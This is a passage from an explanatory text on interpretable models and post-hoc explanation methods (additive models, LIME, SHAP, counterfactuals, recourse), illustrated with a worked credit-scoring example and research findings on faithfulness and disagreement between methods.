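Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with 56 terms to one of the same datasets. Asthma had its own graph, which showed the pattern, and they described two ways to repair it, by deleting the term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern without anyone knowing.

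Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022) points out that the original version suits a health insurer, which presumably wants to forecast deaths under the care patients normally get. A doctor deciding on treatment needs the repaired version. The test data cannot confirm the repair, because they come from patients who received that normal care, so the unrepaired model scores better on them. How far to redraw the asthma term is therefore a medical judgement.

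Deleting a term can also leave much of its effect in place. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) fitted an additive model that identifies people who have had a heart attack. The share of heart attacks it detected was 12.8 percentage points higher for men than for women. Deleting every term that involved sex only cut the gap to 4.3 points, because other factors still carried information about sex. Adding a separate starting value for each sex cut it to 1.0. The model's readable form let people see what they were changing, but using a different threshold for each sex reduced the gap about as much and also worked on boosted trees (large sets of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones).

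### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that institutions should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. The argument has two premises.

Rudin's first argument is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model it explains. If it matched the black box everywhere, it would be a readable version of the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it may not know which cases those are. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while using different factors. Rudin's example is the news organisation ProPublica, which approximated COMPAS with a model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

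This premise doesn't hold for all post-hoc explanations, because a counterfactual explanation doesn't try to reproduce the model. Even with a black box, the example lender could rerun Ana's application with utilisation below 80% and tell her truthfully whether she would have passed. Rudin replies that the smallest change differs from person to person and may depend on facts outside the database. That is a good reason to doubt that counterfactual explanations are enough, but it doesn't make them unfaithful.

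The second premise is that readable models are often as accurate as black boxes when the data are structured and the factors are meaningful. Rudin gives an example from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but the team improved the predictions significantly by interpreting the results and correcting the data. Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that a finite dataset usually allows many models of about equal accuracy, so at least one of them is probably readable. The premise is therefore plausible in general, but a lender still has to check whether it holds for its own loans.

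### Accuracy on tables

The credit-scoring company FICO ran an early public test in 2018, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. The data covered about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, with 23 factors each, and entrants had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Rudin says the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, instead entered an additive model that sorts the factors into ten groups and calculates a risk for each group, and they won one of the awards. FICO scored the overall winner on how useful its explanations were to a data scientist and how long they took to read, so the ranking is weak evidence of accuracy.

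Chen and colleagues later published more informative accuracy figures. Their additive model had an AUC of 0.806, against 0.800 for both the best boosted trees and the best neural network, a difference much smaller than the variation between test samples. Preparing the data mattered more, since cutting the factors into steps raised the AUC of logistic regression from 0.771 to 0.801. Some readable models did badly. For example, a set of rules from another method had an AUC of only 0.621, although it classified 71.1% of cases correctly, against 73.8% for the additive model.

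Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative to models that can be read directly. Developers train them in advance on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. A lender gives the model past loans as examples and a new application, and it predicts the outcome without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) finds some interpretable structure inside one family of these models, but describes their processing as opaque. The lender has no formula to read, and each prediction depends on all the past loans it supplied.

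*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets, and a pretrained tabular model ranked first. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten methods on survey answers from 442,067 people. The table below compares both studies' AUC figures with the older ones.

| Task | Logistic regression | Additive model | Best boosted trees | Best pretrained model |
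|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.849 | not tested |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.784 | not tested |
| Default, FICO data | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.800 | not tested |
| Default, average of 14 datasets | 0.715 | not tested | 0.750 | 0.764 |
| Past heart attack | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.844 |

Additive models match boosted trees in all four rows where researchers tested both. In the heart-attack study, the additive model scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the best pretrained model took about 19 minutes. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of model. Removing two factors, such as a chest scan, that people usually have only after a heart problem lowered every method's performance by about 0.05.

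The credit results are less favourable to Rudin. The best pretrained model, TabPFN-3, beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets. Out of every thousand pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, it ranked about 50 more correctly on average. Its lead over boosted trees was largest when there were few loans to learn from or few defaults. These figures contradict the broader claim in Rudin's later slides that most methods, including sparse ones, are equally accurate on tabular data. They don't settle the question for additive models, which Baesens and colleagues didn't test. Judging by the other rows, an additive model might perform about as well as boosted trees, which would put it about 14 pairs per thousand behind TabPFN-3. However, TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right.

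General rankings can make the pretrained models' lead look larger than it is. *TabArena* (2025) started an ongoing ranking of methods for tabular data. The pretrained model in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) came eleventh of 99 methods, with a rating of 1,676, compared with 1,000 for a standard random forest (an average of many decision trees). According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a gap of 400 points means that the higher-rated method should win about 91% of comparisons. The rating reflects how often a method wins but not the size of its wins. TabPFN-3 beat the best boosted trees on 13 of Baesens and colleagues' 14 credit datasets, which would give it a big lead in such a ranking, but the average margin was only about 0.015.

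The second premise often holds, as Rudin originally put it, but a lender can't assume it does. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or, more mildly, requiring organisations to report how accurate a readable alternative would be. A ban would lead to disputes over whether 0.750 is "equal" to 0.764. The reporting duty is easier to defend because organisations would have to run the comparison missing from the credit study, and a regulator could then ask whether the extra accuracy justifies the loss of readability.

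### Too many terms, and too much to read

An additive model can have too many terms for anyone to read in full. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts readmission to hospital, has 4,456. They show only the six terms that add most to the risk for each of three patients, and argue that fewer than 100 usually matter for any one patient. Such a list may be enough to explain a single prediction, but people found the asthma problem because they could look through the whole pneumonia model, and nobody is going to inspect 4,456 graphs for a similar mistake. Rudin, who cites the finding that people can handle about seven items at once, would presumably not count this model as readable.

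Even a small model may not help the people who use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions but differed in how many factors they used and whether their inner workings were visible. Participants who could see inside a model with few factors were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when it was right. Seeing inside a model also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers think participants had too much information to take in.

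This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the pneumonia case, because the two tasks were different. Caruana and colleagues were auditing a model before anyone used it, and they had plenty of time and enough medical knowledge to find the asthma graph strange. The participants were deciding how much to trust particular predictions. The formula is therefore probably most useful to the example lender's internal validator. Showing it to the loan officer might do harm, so the lender should test its effect before assuming that it helps with oversight.

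### Images and free text

All these models need inputs that mean something on their own, such as a late payment or a temperature. A single pixel in an X-ray has no such meaning, so a curve for each pixel would not help a doctor. For images, Rudin proposes building the explanation into a neural network. During training, the network picks out typical parts of the training images, such as the head of a particular kind of bird. It then compares parts of a new image with these prototypes and classifies the image by a weighted sum of the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are harder to train but about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

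The weighted sum is the network's actual calculation, so it is more faithful than a post-hoc explanation. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a doctor could see that it matched a shadow on an X-ray to one in an earlier case without knowing whether it had compared their shape, their brightness or a mark left by the scanner. Rudin criticises heat maps because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them, and prototypes only partly solve that problem.

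A developer can use free text in a readable model by first turning it into ordinary factors. The readmission data included summaries of doctors' notes alongside test results, and the additive model treated them like any other input. If a language model wrote such summaries, the curves would still be readable, but the step from note to factor would be a black box. A hospital could see exactly how much "poor response to treatment" added to a patient's predicted risk without knowing why the language model had put that phrase in the record.

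## Explanations computed after the model is built

A lender that scores applicants with boosted trees or a pretrained model has no list of deductions to copy into a refusal letter. It can still run the model on altered copies of an application and see how the output changes, and many post-hoc explanations come from this kind of probing. The two main types are attributions, which divide the output among the input factors, and counterfactual explanations, which identify changes to the inputs that would have changed the decision. The example lender needs neither, but its formula is short enough that anyone can use it to check both methods' results.

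### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, an attribution method. It relies on the idea that a model may behave simply near one case even if nobody can describe it as a whole. LIME makes copies of the case with some features randomly switched off, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the original. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, by minimising

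Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

where f(z) is the black box's output for copy z, g(z) is the simple model's output, and π(z) is the weight, which shrinks as copies get less like the original. The user limits how many factors g may contain. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

Switching Ana's three marks on and off gives eight copies of her profile. Suppose the weights fall so steeply that only her own profile and the three profiles one mark away count. The fit then assigns 90 points to the late payment, 80 to utilisation and 20 to the new job. These figures correctly predict the effect of changing any one mark, but they imply that an applicant with no marks would score 750, when the true score is 700. If all eight copies count equally, the figures become 65, 55 and 20, and the simple model gives Ana a score of 572.5 instead of 560. So the user's choice of neighbourhood size can change the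 points assigned to the late payment by 25.

LIME can still be useful to a developer. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The program classified 94% of the posts held back for testing correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. As with the asthma graph, the explanation revealed a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy figure.

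### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP, with factors as the players and the model's output as the winnings. The method starts with no factors, adds them one at a time, and records how much the output changes when each one arrives. Because the change can depend on which factors are already there, it averages over every possible order:

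φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out factor i. There are n factors, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the output when only the factors in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n factors in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

Ana's three marks are a late payment, high utilisation and a new job, and they can be added in six different orders to the record of an applicant with no marks and 700 points. In three of the orders, the late payment is added before the high utilisation and lowers the score by 40 points. In the other three, it is added afterwards and lowers the score by 90, because it also triggers the 50-point penalty for the combination. The average is 65. High utilisation lowers the score by 30 or 80 in the same way, for an average of 55, and the new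 job always lowers it by 20. The three figures add up to 140, the whole gap between 700 and Ana's 560, with the combination penalty split evenly between the late payment and the high utilisation.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties: the contributions add up to the output, an absent factor gets nothing, and a factor's share does not fall if the model changes so that the factor contributes more. LIME's usual weights violate the first or third property, as the 572.5 for Ana illustrates. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the user replaces those weights with ones from a particular formula.

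The number of model runs needed for the exact calculation doubles with each added factor. Three factors need eight runs, but thirty need more than a billion, so most software works from samples or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) instead puts the inputs into six groups, which takes only 64 runs for each comparison but makes the explanation less specific. If the explanation attributes a rejection mainly to the revolving credit group, the applicant doesn't know whether the cause was a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them.

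### The baseline can change the main reason

The uniqueness proof assumes a definition of an "absent" factor. Card utilisation can't simply be left out of a loan application, so the method has to substitute a value. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that different ways of choosing that value give very different results, and concluded that the proof doesn't meaningfully support any one of them over the others.

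The substituted values form the baseline. Ana's attributions above used an applicant with no marks, but the example lender could reasonably compare her with somebody else:

| Ana compared with | Baseline score | Late payment | Utilisation | New job | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with no marks | 700 | 65 | 55 | 20 | 140 |
| Applicant with high utilisation and a new job | 650 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
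| Applicant with a late payment and a new job | 640 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Average over the six passing profiles | 666.7 | 51.7 | 45 | 10 | 106.7 |

The lowest-scoring applicant who passes has a score of 640. That applicant also has a late payment and short tenure, so the calculation attributes Ana's whole shortfall of 80 to utilisation. Compared with the next-lowest passing applicant, who scored 650, it attributes the whole shortfall to the late payment. Every row is a correct Shapley calculation on the same formula. A lender that had to give Ana one main reason could therefore truthfully give either, and could choose the less awkward one.

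Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found a milder version of this on real loans. They built a five-factor model on data from the lending platform Lending Club and examined a high-income borrower whom the model would have rejected, with a predicted default risk of 0.28. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 to the difference in risk. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05, the same factors contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Recently opened accounts were the largest factor in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11. But the comparison with all applicants would have suggested that the borrower's debt-to-income ratio had nothing to do with the rejection.

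Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the question before the baseline. "Why did this applicant fail when others passed?" calls for a comparison with people who passed, and that seems the right question for a refusal letter. Several groups could still serve as the comparison, and US guidance on credit refusals suggests more than one. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses a single reference point in the acceptance region, made from the 75th percentile of each factor. In one worked example, this attributes about 59% of the refusal to the age of the applicant's credit and 31% to recent credit inquiries. A reference built one factor at a time may not resemble any real borrower. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* avoids this problem by drawing real applicants from a band of passing scores, but acknowledges that the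 Shapley rule gives no reason to prefer this choice.

Averaging over many baselines can hide a factor's influence, because positive and negative contributions cancel out. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day contributed only 3 rentals on average to a prediction of 210, yet it was the largest factor in over 60% of the individual comparisons. The average is also imprecise when the sample is small. With 100 randomly chosen comparison cases, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's contribution ran from −36 to 15, so the explanation could not establish whether the hour had raised or lowered the prediction.

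Some baselines attribute a model's output to factors that the model ignores. Merrick and Taly describe a hypothetical removal firm whose model recommends every man and no woman, in a population where all the good lifters are men. SHAP's original definition fills in absent factors from people who share the applicant's known values. Knowing that an applicant lifts well therefore reveals that he is a man, so lifting gets half the attribution, 0.05 out of 0.10. If the values come from the whole population instead, being male gets all 0.10. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would need to know which definition the software used. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the same effect in a mortality model, where body mass index got a large share of the attribution although it was not an input.

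It is unclear whether choosing a better Shapley version helps the people who read the attributions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 case reviews with one of eight Shapley versions or no explanation. No version reliably improved their accuracy, but several raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Participants found some versions confusing, including the one closest to Merrick and Taly's advice, which compares a case only with cases that had a chosen output. The participants were judging other people's cases, so refused borrowers might react differently.

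### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is told that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one later, and argued that none of these requires knowing the model's internal logic.

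Finding the explanation is an optimisation problem. Developers normally hold the data fixed and adjust the model's weights until its outputs fit. Here the method holds the model fixed and adjusts the applicant's data:

minimise over x′: λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The applicant's real data are x, the altered data are x′, and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The first term penalises distance from that output, and the second penalises distance from the real data. The method solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the model's output for x′ is close enough to y′. The difference between x and x′ is then approximately the smallest change that reverses the decision.

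"Smallest" depends on the distance d, and a careless choice produces nonsense. Wachter and colleagues built a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then asked what would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the method preferred to alter the grade average, because its numbers are small, and it proposed averages of −1.6 and 8.4. They recommend a different measure:

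d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of factor k, which measures how far people typically are from the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when people vary widely on that factor. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most factors unchanged, so the explanation stays short. With this measure, one student would have reached the average with an exam score of 34 instead of 39.

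For a Black student in the same data, the closest counterfactual was a white student with an exam score of 33.5. This is direct evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to reach the target.

The recommended measure doesn't work for the example lender because it divides by the median deviation, which is zero for a yes-or-no mark unless exactly half of applicants have it. The obvious substitute is to count how many marks change. By that count, the two changes from Ana's GDPR letter are equally small. Lower utilisation would give her 640 points, and no late payment would give her 650.

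Ana's new job shows the difference between the two families. Attribution against an applicant with no marks gives the job 20 of the 140 points, and it did lower her score. But removing it alone would have left her at 580, and she would still have been refused. If the lender sent her a ranked list of three factors, she might reasonably stay in a job she dislikes for a year and then be refused again.

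Neither successful change is necessary, since the other would also have worked. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods look for sufficient ones. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, which for Ana would mean showing her both changes. The search for counterfactuals often starts from random points, so running it twice can produce different advice. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) give DiCE, a popular counterfactual method, their lowest mark for stability. Their marks are judgements, however, which they revised from a first draft by ChatGPT.

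### From a counterfactual to recourse

A counterfactual offers recourse only if the person can make the change. Ana cannot undo a late payment, though it will drop out of the past year's record if she waits. She also cannot speed up her first year in the job. Utilisation is the only factor she can change soon, provided she has the money.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions behind advice of this kind. The first is that a change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do. "Increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, working more hours or changing employers, and these affect other factors differently. Changing employers resets the applicant's length of employment, which can cancel the benefit of the higher pay. Waiting for a raise increases it, so a smaller raise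 than the lender specified might be enough.

The example lender's applicants could have the same problem. Someone with a late payment, high utilisation and a long-held job scores 580, and would score 660 after paying down the card. If they moved to a better-paid job to get the money, they would no longer have a long-held job and would score only 640. Closing a spare card to look more responsible could also lower the score, because it reduces the total limit and raises utilisation.

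Wachter and colleagues deliberately left such causal links out. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and that people checking their files for errors don't need them. This is a good argument when a person wants to contest a decision. If the late payment on Ana's file belongs to somebody else, correcting it changes nothing else about her. The argument is much weaker when the lender is giving advice, because people can't change one factor while keeping everything else in their lives the same.

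The second assumption is that statistics can make different factors comparable. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two lenders could advise the same person differently. The applicant cares about the money, time and effort each change would take, but these vary from person to person and neither dataset contains them.

Third, the advice assumes that a factor matters only to this decision. An applicant who plans to change jobs for better health insurance would be foolish to stay in their current job to protect a credit score. Leaving a factor out can also hurt applicants. If the lender tells someone to reduce their debt but doesn't mention length of employment, that person may change jobs and unknowingly spoil their next application.

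The fourth assumption is that the model is stable, responds in one direction, and has only two outcomes. Without the monotonic constraints described earlier, someone who overshoots the target might end up worse off. Lenders also set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans, so advice on how to get an expensive loan may not help a borrower who wants a cheap one.

### Advice that expires

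Suppose Ana spends six months paying down her card, and the lender meanwhile raises its pass mark to 645. When she reapplies, she scores 640 and the lender refuses her again. The original explanation was true, but it was based on the old pass mark.

This is likely to happen often. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain credit models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change. Explanations can cause some of that change in behaviour. If thousands of applicants follow the same advice and pay down their cards, low credit utilisation may stop distinguishing safe borrowers from risky ones.

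Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could freeze the model for each refused applicant, so that the old rule applies to their next application, or promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated conditions within a set period. Either remedy would have protected Ana, but it would have shifted the risk to the lender, which may have raised its pass mark because more borrowers were defaulting. A short time limit would reduce that risk, but an applicant who needs six months to save could easily miss the deadline.

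A technical alternative is to look for changes that would still work if the rule became stricter. The example lender could add a safety margin of 45 points and search for changes that bring Ana to 645 instead of 600. She would then have to complete a year in her job as well as pay down the card, which would bring her to 660. This advice would still work under the new pass mark, but it would make her wait even if the pass mark never changed. It could also fail if the lender changed the deductions. If it deducted 70 points for a late payment instead of 40, her score would be 630 instead of 660.

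The margin therefore makes the condition more durable, but the applicant has to do more to meet it, and it covers only the changes that somebody allowed for. A promise is more valuable to an individual refused borrower. The lender could sensibly combine the two by promising to honour the easier condition for a few months and describing the harder one as a safer target after that.

### Reasons without recourse

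According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), US lenders commonly use SHAP or LIME to pick the factors they name in refusal notices. Cheon and colleagues tested how often changing those factors would help an applicant get approved. For each factor, they worked out which values a person could reach, given basic limits (for example, nobody can get younger, and a longer account history means a higher age). The responsiveness score is the share of those reachable values that would reverse the decision if the person changed only that factor and anything that necessarily changes with it.

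Suppose Ana's utilisation was 90% and she could lower it to any whole percentage from 0 to 89. Of those 90 values, 81 would get her approved, so utilisation would score 0.9. Her job tenure would score 0, because changing it alone would never reverse the refusal.

On a version of the FICO home-equity data, a logistic regression refused 56.1% of 5,842 applicants. Among those refused, 41.0% could have reversed the decision by changing one factor and 36.8% only by changing two or more together. The other 22.2% had no recourse. With boosted trees, the share without recourse was 53.1%. These are best-case figures because the analysis excluded only changes that are impossible for everyone, and a real applicant may also lack the money or time to make the others.

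Cheon and colleagues then built the explanations that the refused applicants would have received, each naming up to four factors. For the logistic regression, 77.3% of the SHAP explanations and 92.7% of the LIME explanations named no factor that could reverse the decision by itself. Some of these failures were unavoidable, because 59% of the applicants needed several changes or had no recourse. But among the 41% whom one change would have helped, SHAP named a useful factor for only a little over half, and LIME for fewer than one in five. Restricting SHAP to factors that people can change in principle reduced the failures only slightly, from 77.3% to 70.3%. Results were better on another dataset, though SHAP still failed 46.8% of the refused applicants.

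Naming a useful factor may not be enough either, if the lender leaves out the direction and amount of change needed. In a boosted-tree model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with utilisation of 99% who would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. Another, who earned 4,100 a month, could have got the loan only by earning at least 581 less. Fewer than 7% of the explanations for this model named even one factor that could lead to approval when changed alone, at any value past a threshold, and in the direction most people would expect. A monotonic constraint would have prevented both anomalies, which is another reason to build one into any model that lenders use to give advice.

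As a remedy, they propose listing only responsive factors. When no change would help, they suggest that the lender could withhold the explanation and notify developers or regulators instead. Listing only responsive factors is sensible for applicants who want recourse. Withholding the explanation is harder to accept, because a refused applicant may want to contest the decision. Barocas and colleagues observe that people may need to hear about precisely the factors they cannot change, particularly under laws meant to prevent discrimination. A list of responsive factors would have left out the gender and age of the customer whom Svea Ekonomi refused, which made up much of the customer's case.

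A lender can avoid this conflict by giving the two kinds of information separately. Ana's letter could list what counted against her, including the new job, and then state that paying down the card is the one change that would help soon.

### Who chooses the explanation

All these methods leave choices to the lender, and Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives the lender a new kind of power over the applicant. The lender can choose the baseline, the distance measure, the number of reasons and the outcome that a counterfactual aims for, all without making a false statement. If several interest rates are possible, for example, it could tell an applicant how to qualify for the rate that earns the lender the most.

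A well-meaning lender would need to know about Ana's savings, health, family and plans to recommend the change that suits her best. Collecting this information to give her more control over her life would also invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues compare this with people willingly telling a lawyer such things when they hire one, but a lawyer has a duty to act in the client's interest and a lender usually doesn't.

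Giving people more counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes themselves, would let them use their own knowledge instead. Lenders may resist because each answer reveals part of the model, an objection the US Chamber of Commerce raised in Colorado. A letter with Ana's own score and the scores for all three single changes would disclose four of the eight possible results, so publishing a scorecard this small would give away little more.

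## When an explanation misstates what the model did

A bank that uses LIME or SHAP to explain the decisions of a boosted-tree model could send out a false explanation without knowing it, because it has no readable formula to check the explanation against.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what it is taken to mean. The attribution correctly gives 55 points as the average contribution of Ana's utilisation to the gap between her and an applicant with no marks. If Ana takes it to mean that paying down her card will add 55 points, that reading is false, because doing so would add 80.

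Sovrano and colleagues further divide faithfulness into three conditions. A faithful explanation names only factors that influenced the output, omits only factors that did not, and covers the model's whole rationale. A letter that mentioned only Ana's late payment would meet the first condition but fail the other two.

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing people find it, so researchers can measure it by asking them, without running the model. If a bank chose its explanation method by asking loan officers which letters read best, it would be selecting for plausibility and might well reject a method that correctly reported an embarrassing factor.

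Stability means that similar cases get similar explanations. It is usually desirable, but a faithful explanation can be unstable. Suppose an applicant has a late payment and a long-held job, and their utilisation falls from 81% to 79%. Compared with an applicant with no marks, the late payment's share drops from 65 points to 40, although the late payment itself has not changed, because the lender's formula has a jump between those two utilisation values. A stable explanation can also be unfaithful. For example, a method that attributed every refusal to low income would be perfectly stable but always wrong about the example lender.

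### Testing without an answer key

The commonest test of faithfulness resets the factors that an explanation names and runs the model again:

effect of named factors = f(x with those factors reset) − f(x)

If a letter gave Ana's income as the reason for her refusal, resetting her income would change nothing, which would show that the letter was false. Resetting her new job adds 20 points, but the lender still refuses her. Resetting the late payment and the utilisation together adds 120 points, and she passes with 680. A companion test keeps the named factors and resets everything else. With only the late payment and high utilisation left, she scores 580 and the lender still refuses her, so those two factors are enough for the refusal.

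Resetting one factor at a time can miss factors that are each enough to produce the result alone. Suppose a hospital alarm sounds if either of two blood tests is high, and a patient's are both high. Resetting either one leaves the alarm on, which suggests that neither mattered. Testing combinations solves this but, as with Shapley values, the computation required grows quickly with the number of factors.

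The tester also has to choose the reset value, which brings back the baseline problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that setting a factor to a baseline value suits debugging, while averaging over people who share the applicant's known values shows what the factor predicts in real data. It adds that the two methods agree only when the factors are independent. Setting values this way can also create impossible borrowers, such as someone with ten credit cards and no credit history, and the model's output for them may reveal little about real ones. Developers can avoid such inputs by retraining the model without the factor, but then they are no longer testing the model that refused the applicant.

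Knowing the true importance of each factor would settle these questions, but *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is typically unavailable for the black boxes people most want to explain. Someone who knew it would have little need for the explanation. Researchers can test a method on a formula whose answer they know, like the example lender's, but success with three marks doesn't guarantee success with hundreds of interacting inputs.

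### When methods disagree

Because there is no known correct explanation to check against, many data scientists compare several methods and hope the results agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance firms. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal under one method and against refusal under another.

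The researchers based six measures on the complaints they heard. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top factors that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts a shared factor only if both explanations rank it in the same position. The researchers then applied LIME, a version of SHAP, and four gradient methods to models built on four datasets. Gradient methods use how fast a model's output changes as an input changes.

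For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk labels from seven factors, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods tended to rank the factors in opposite orders for multiple defendants, giving negative rank correlations. For news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. The results for images depended on how the methods divided up the picture. LIME and SHAP, which used large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that worked pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001.

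Two explanations of the same model can disagree and both be correct. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, while a Shapley value measures an input's contribution relative to a baseline. In practice, users don't know which one answers their question. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to researchers and practitioners, in 86% of responses the participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

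*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would make a bank's reports more consistent. But two methods can agree on a wrong explanation, so the bank would still need to test the methods against the model.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

A refused borrower may be unable to tell, even from a perfectly computed attribution, which way to change a factor. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the baseline. In a linear method, if the factors don't interact, each one gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds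 up gradients along a path from the baseline to the case.

Suppose two lenders score people on income alone. Both give a borrower who earns 40,000 a score of 600, and both have an average score of 650. Any complete attribution method must attribute −50 to income at both lenders. Yet around 40,000, the first lender's score might rise with income while the second's falls. A borrower who sees only the −50 can't tell whether earning slightly more would raise their score.

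The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For any test that relies only on the attribution to decide how the model behaves near a person,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance that it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent, each measured on the model where the test does worst. The sensitivity and specificity of a coin toss also add up to 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

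The proof assumes that the factor varies continuously and that the baseline includes cases some distance from the person. It also assumes that the model could be any of a rich class of functions, including those made of straight pieces joined together. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last assumption, but linear models do not. The theorem also doesn't cover the example lender's three marks, because they are yes-or-no. Boosted trees don't strictly fit the assumptions either, because their outputs move in steps, though a similar argument would probably work for them.

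SHAP could fail in the worst case and still do well on the models people actually build, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and examined 20 test cases per network. They tested whether each method could be used to determine if raising a factor would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the factor at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. LIME and gradients sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

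They suggest changing the factor and running the model again, which is also how a counterfactual explanation works. Their results fit Cheon and colleagues' finding that most SHAP explanations of refused loans named no factor that could reverse the refusal by itself. To tell applicants what would reverse a refusal, a lender should therefore test the change on the model rather than infer its effect from an attribution.

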